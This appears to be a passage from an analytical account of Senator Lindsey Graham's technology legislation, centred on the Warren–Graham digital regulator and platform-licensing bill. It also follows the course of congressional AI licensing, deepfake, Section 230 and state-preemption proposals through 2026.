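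The essay combined two sets of complaints. Graham had talked for years about bullied children and families who could not sue, and his statement on the bill was almost entirely about them. Warren's complaints concerned data, privacy, national security and competition. In her 2019 presidential campaign she had proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook and barring large marketplaces from selling their own goods on their sites, and the bill included a version of that ban. Graham had already supported antitrust legislation when he co-sponsored the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in 2021, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products.

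They disagreed more about what platforms should take down. Many Republicans thought the companies removed too much, and many Democrats thought they removed too little. The bill would have regulated the platforms' procedures without settling how much they should remove. Platforms would have had to publish their rules and let users appeal decisions to remove a post or to leave up prohibited material. A conservative whose post had been removed would have used the same process as a mother who wanted a video of her child taken down.

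Eight organizations endorsed the bill. Most were progressive or antitrust groups, such as Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project, and none was conservative. Raven, a group that works against child exploitation, was closest to Graham's concerns. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large platforms, said in Warren's release that Congress had failed to act and the companies had failed to regulate themselves. Of the nine supporters quoted in the release, only Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute mentioned the license. The others praised the commission, the privacy rules or the competition rules, all of which could have existed without the license.

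### Critics and replies

Critics from business and free-market groups responded within hours. The senators had presented the commission as the successor to older regulators, and *The Washington Times* compared it to the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Bradley (2023), the policy chief of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, criticized another of the senators' models, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads, and noted that the bill to abolish it had passed by unanimous consent. The economist Langlois (2023) similarly argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the record of the railroad and communications commissions should make people wary of a new one.

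The Interstate Commerce Commission's record is a serious problem for anyone who wants a licensing agency. From 1935 the commission also regulated trucking. A new trucking company needed its permission to operate, and existing companies could object. They did so for decades, which kept prices high. But under the Warren–Graham bill, a new competitor to Facebook would not have needed a license until it was already huge, so Facebook could not have used the licensing office to keep it out of the market. Large companies could still have tried to shape the new commission's rules once those rules applied to them.

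Wolfe (2023), in *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham Will Break the Internet*, argued that the senators never showed how consumers were worse off. Google Flights makes planning a trip easier, she wrote, and nobody has to use it. This was a good objection to the bill's competition title. Courts applying antitrust law usually weigh the harm a company's conduct does to competition against its benefits, but the bill would have banned practices such as favoring one's own products even when customers benefited. Her claim that the large tech companies were already losing their dominance was less convincing. She cited Facebook's shrinking daily audience, but Meta had reported the day before that this audience had grown by 5 percent in a year.

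The technology policy think tank ITIF (2023) said that the senators had misdiagnosed the problem because most people spend their time online on trivial things, such as catching up with friends and watching silly videos. That is true, but it doesn't answer a complaint about harm to a minority. The national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children received about 32 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2022, nearly all of them from online companies. Many were duplicates, but the remainder was still substantial.

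ITIF's argument about free speech was stronger. It warned that licensing would invite political interference, since officials who disliked what a platform published could threaten its right to operate. *Licensing Social-Media Companies Makes No Sense*, a reply by the free-market think tank R Street to Graham's earlier remarks about social media, argued that such a license would be a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. American courts almost never allow prior restraints. The paper also asked conservatives whether they would trust the Biden administration to license Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

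The bill was more careful than the remarks R Street attacked. The platforms would have written their own content rules, and the office could have revoked a license only for illegal conduct. But users who lost an appeal could have complained to the commission, whose officials would then have had to decide whether a post broke the platform's rules. A company worried about its license would have had a strong reason to guess what those officials wanted. Graham himself encouraged the suspicion that the bill would give officials influence over content. A CCIA campaign quoted him saying that a system was needed because "your content can be taken down because somebody doesn't like you". In 2024 the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed, which would have made this part of the bill harder to defend.

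CCIA also said that at least seven federal bodies already regulated technology companies. Bennet and colleagues replied that dividing the work among agencies leaves gaps that rich companies can exploit, and that Congress had created specialized regulators for food and drugs, communications and aviation when those industries became complex and risky. Their reply was a fair defense of having an expert agency but a weaker defense of this bill, which would have kept the FTC and the Justice Department in place and given them and the new agency overlapping powers.

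In a letter to the *New York Times*, reprinted in The Technology Liberation Front's *America Does Not Need a Digital Consumer Protection Commission* (2023), Adam Thierer of R Street wrote that a licensing authority would stall American AI and let China catch up. The license would hardly have done that, since it did not require companies to get approval for new models. The ban on conflicts of interest was a better target for his criticism, because a forced sale of their cloud businesses could have considerably slowed Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which get much of the money they spend on AI from cloud computing.

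### What became of the bill

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Warren and Graham introduced it. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists them as its only sponsors, and Congress Docket's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no further action after the referral. The committee should have been receptive, since Graham was its senior Republican and Durbin, its chair, had been interested in a new agency the year before. Even Bennet and Welch, who signed the letter to Schumer, did not sponsor the bill and kept promoting their own version alongside it.

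The bill's breadth probably hurt it. A senator who wanted its privacy rules or its protections for children also had to accept the breakup of Amazon's marketplace and a federal license. Narrower bills had already struggled. Reuters' *US senators Warren, Graham kick off bipartisan anti-Big Tech push* noted that proposals to restrain the large technology companies had fallen short in Congress for several years. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said this bill combined the unpopular ideas that had sunk the American Innovation and Choice Online Act.

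The Warren–Graham bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so its sponsors would have had to reintroduce it for Congress to consider it again. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and Grassley reintroduced the narrower competition bill on June 10, 2026, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Slams Reintroduction of American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026).

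## Graham's later positions and the fate of AI licensing, 2023 to 2026

Graham is not known to have called for AI licensing again after July 2023. He asked again for a new agency in the January 2024 letter to Schumer. He also asked for one at a hearing that month, where he spoke of taking a company's license away, but there he was talking about social media. His main AI bill after that relied on lawsuits. He is not known to have rejected licensing either, so this doesn't show that he changed his mind.

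### Social media first

On September 13, 2023, Schumer brought the heads of large technology companies to a closed forum on AI. Graham did not attend, and he compared the forum to meeting with beer distributors to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). He objected to taking advice on AI from social media companies, which he called "completely out of control".

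Communications Daily also wrote that AI licensing was gaining momentum, and called the Warren–Graham bill the first to envision it. That description overstated the bill's connection to AI licensing, because the bill based its license on the size of a platform.

On January 31, 2024, the heads of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord testified to the Judiciary Committee about the sexual exploitation of children. Graham told them they had "blood on your hands". He described what had happened to the son of Brandon Guffey, a Republican state legislator from South Carolina. Extortionists in Nigeria posed as a girl on Instagram and persuaded the son to send sexual photos. They kept threatening him after he paid them, and he killed himself.

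Graham then repeated his list from May 2023 of ways to deal with a dangerous product. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis* (2025), he said Congress could allow lawsuits, pass consumer protection laws, or create "a commission of sorts" that could fine a company or "take your license away if you have a license". This is the closest he is known to have come to repeating his proposal. He joked that he and Warren had "almost nothing in common", but said they both saw an abuse that needed fixing. He mentioned AI only in passing. After warning that foreign actors might use the platforms to attack American democracy that year, he said, "We're exposed, and AI is just starting."

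Welch was more direct and asked each executive about the idea of an agency. Zuckerberg said it "could be a reasonable solution" but had pros and cons compared with leaving each issue to a separate agency. Evan Spiegel of Snap agreed the idea had merit, and the other three gave vaguer answers.

Graham spent more of his questions on lawsuits. He asked Zuckerberg whether Guffey should be allowed to sue. "I think that they can sue us," Zuckerberg said, and Graham replied that Guffey couldn't. Zuckerberg was right that anyone can file a suit, but Graham had the stronger argument. Durbin had just described a girl whom a predator had groomed over Snapchat from the age of 12. She sued the company, and the court dismissed her case under Section 230.

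Graham also asked Discord's chief executive, Jason Citron, whether he supported five child-safety bills that the committee had approved unanimously. Citron did not clearly endorse any of them. The bills relied on lawsuits, criminal law and reporting duties. Only the REPORT Act became law, in May 2024. It widened companies' duty to report child exploitation and required them to keep the evidence longer.

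Graham put material on Britain's Online Safety Act into the hearing record. The law lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block its service. Ofcom has much of the power Graham wanted for his commission, although the law doesn't require companies to get a license.

### Lawsuits over deepfakes

Graham's most direct work on AI was the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos, often made with AI). Durbin introduced it with Graham, Klobuchar and Hawley on January 30, 2024, the day before the hearing. A 2022 law already let people sue over the release of real intimate images without their consent. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have amended that law to cover forgeries.

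The bill covered forgeries that showed an identifiable victim and looked just like authentic images. It passed the Senate unanimously in July 2024. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill*, Graham said it would give victims "civil recourse" and said he hoped for "more to come on social media reform".

The House did not pass the deepfakes bill, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in the next Congress. According to Axios' *Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill* (2026), Durbin brought it back to the Senate floor in January 2026 amid an outcry over sexual images that users were making with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. The bill would let victims sue the creators of forgeries for at least $150,000, and for more if the forgery was retaliatory or led to harassment or assault, according to The Washington Times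 (2026). The Senate passed it again on January 13. It was still pending in the House in November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

A right to sue would help a woman who knows that a former boyfriend made the images, if he can afford to pay damages. It would help much less if the forger were anonymous or a 15-year-old classmate. Suing the company behind the chatbot would be harder, because she would have to persuade a court that the company, and not just its user, had created the forgery. A licensing agency could have required tests, before release, of whether the chatbot would undress people in photographs. Congress dealt with publication in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, without consent and required platforms to remove them within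 48 hours of a victim's request.

### State AI laws and national standards

In 2025 Congress came close to restricting state AI regulation. The House's version of that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, would have preempted state AI laws by barring states from enforcing most of them for ten years. It would not have created a license, federal safety rules or a new right to sue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the measure to pressure states through federal broadband money.

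Forty state attorneys general, including Republican Tim Griffin of Arkansas, objected to the original moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it (Arkansas Attorney General, *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium*, 2025). Graham voted with the majority, since Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

Graham chaired the Budget Committee, which assembled the bill from the work of other committees, but Cruz led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. Graham is not known to have publicly explained his vote. The vote is weak evidence of his views, because a compromise on the moratorium had just collapsed and even Cruz voted to strike the measure.

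The White House and its allies tried again that winter, seeking to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill, according to Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*. That failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as Corporate Compliance Insights recounted. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court but could not repeal them.

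Graham discussed AI regulation that month in an interview with Paul Gigot of the *Wall Street Journal*. "You're going to have to have national standards, or else you'll drive everybody crazy," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *'You'll drive everybody crazy!' Trump ally undercuts him on key regulation issue*. He wanted "some guardrails" on how companies develop the technology, but warned that the country would fall behind with "too much government". The headline exaggerated his disagreement with Trump, whose order also called for a national framework in place of differing state laws.

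His one concrete example was about liability. He said the owner of a driverless car that runs someone over is "on the hook", and he expected Congress to make a big decision about this in 2026. But the owner may have been asleep in the back seat when the software failed to detect a pedestrian. Making the owner pay gives the manufacturer less reason to fix the software, while a manufacturer that has to pay must include the cost of accidents in the car's price. Graham didn't say which he preferred.

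Graham sounded more worried about overregulation than he had in May 2023. But a license can be a national standard, and in his reported remarks he did not rule one out. Nor did he address Trump's decision that month to let Nvidia sell more powerful AI chips to China. Graham is not known to have taken a major position on those sales, or to have returned to the question about armed drones he had asked Altman.

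### Section 230 and chatbots

Graham's last big technology bill was the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which he introduced on December 17, 2025 with four other Republicans and five Democrats. It would have repealed Section 230 two years after enactment. The bill is a few pages long, and most of it fixes cross-references in other laws. It contains nothing about AI, licenses or a new agency.

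The two-year delay was partly a bargaining tactic. In the announcement from Senator Lindsey Graham's office, Blumenthal said that the companies could negotiate reforms now or lose their immunity forever. Graham spoke there only about social media. He then led a letter asking Senate leaders for a vote in February 2026. Fox News reported that the letter listed AI deepfake pornography, the grooming of children and the sale of fentanyl-laced pills among the harms that Section 230 kept out of court. In a statement to the network, Graham complained that "there is no meaningful regulation" and said he wanted both lawsuits and regulations, but did not mention a license.

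Repealing Section 230 would have ended social networks' protection from suits over deepfakes that their users post. It would have removed only a possible defense for companies sued over their chatbots' own answers, because courts had not settled whether the law covered those answers.

A Florida case shows why that mattered less than it might seem. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Even with Section 230 still in force, Garcia had got further than many parents who sued social networks.

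Other senators wrote bills aimed at chatbots. In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed denying companies Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI. In September 2025 Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over a defective AI system as they can over a defective car. A month later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. Graham was not an original sponsor of any of the three bills.

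Graham died of an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, on July 11, 2026, at age 71, according to CBS News' *Sen. Lindsey Graham dies at 71 from aortic dissection*. South Carolina's governor, Henry McMaster, appointed the senator's sister, Darline Graham, to serve out his term.

### Licensing without Graham

In September 2023, four months after the hearing with Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley offered the clearest congressional plan for licensing AI. Their one-page framework proposed a licensing regime run by an independent body, as PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reported. It would have covered companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks,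 control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework answered most of the questions Graham had left open in May. It named GPT-4, which was already on sale and which Altman's version would have exempted, and set out requirements for applicants. It also included Hawley's private right of action and would have made clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies.

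Hawley had opposed a new agency in May, but he told Communications Daily in September that licensing could be "sensible" if it made companies' operations more transparent. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, objected that licensing could put American firms at a disadvantage against foreign rivals and that only big companies could afford to deal with regulators.

Support for the idea did not lead to a licensing law. Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which they introduced in April 2024, relied on voluntary standards.

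Altman's position had moved by May 8, 2025, when he testified to the Commerce Committee. When Cruz asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm the United States in the race to develop AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had answered "Yes" when Graham asked whether his tools should need a license. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because Cruz was asking about a burdensome system and Altman had wanted a license only for the most capable future models, though such a license would still be a form of prior approval.

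Blumenthal and Hawley also moved away from a full license. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to take part in an Energy Department testing program. A developer that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The system would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not let the department keep it off the market even if testing showed that it helps people make biological weapons.

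Interest in regulation rose sharply in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dated the rise to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

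In September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Other senators were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). A company could release a model before answering the secretary's questions. This would avoid the delay of licensing, but the questions might come too late if others had already copied the model.

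Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were pending by then, but they had little chance of passing quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. At the end of the month, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November elections, a weak one on electricity costs. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

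The White House chose voluntary commitments, and on September 29, 2026, AI companies signed an accord with Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

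Altman's 2023 plan included outside audits, but alongside a license and mandatory tests. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can report it, but the company, which needs no federal license that an agency could revoke, can still release the model.
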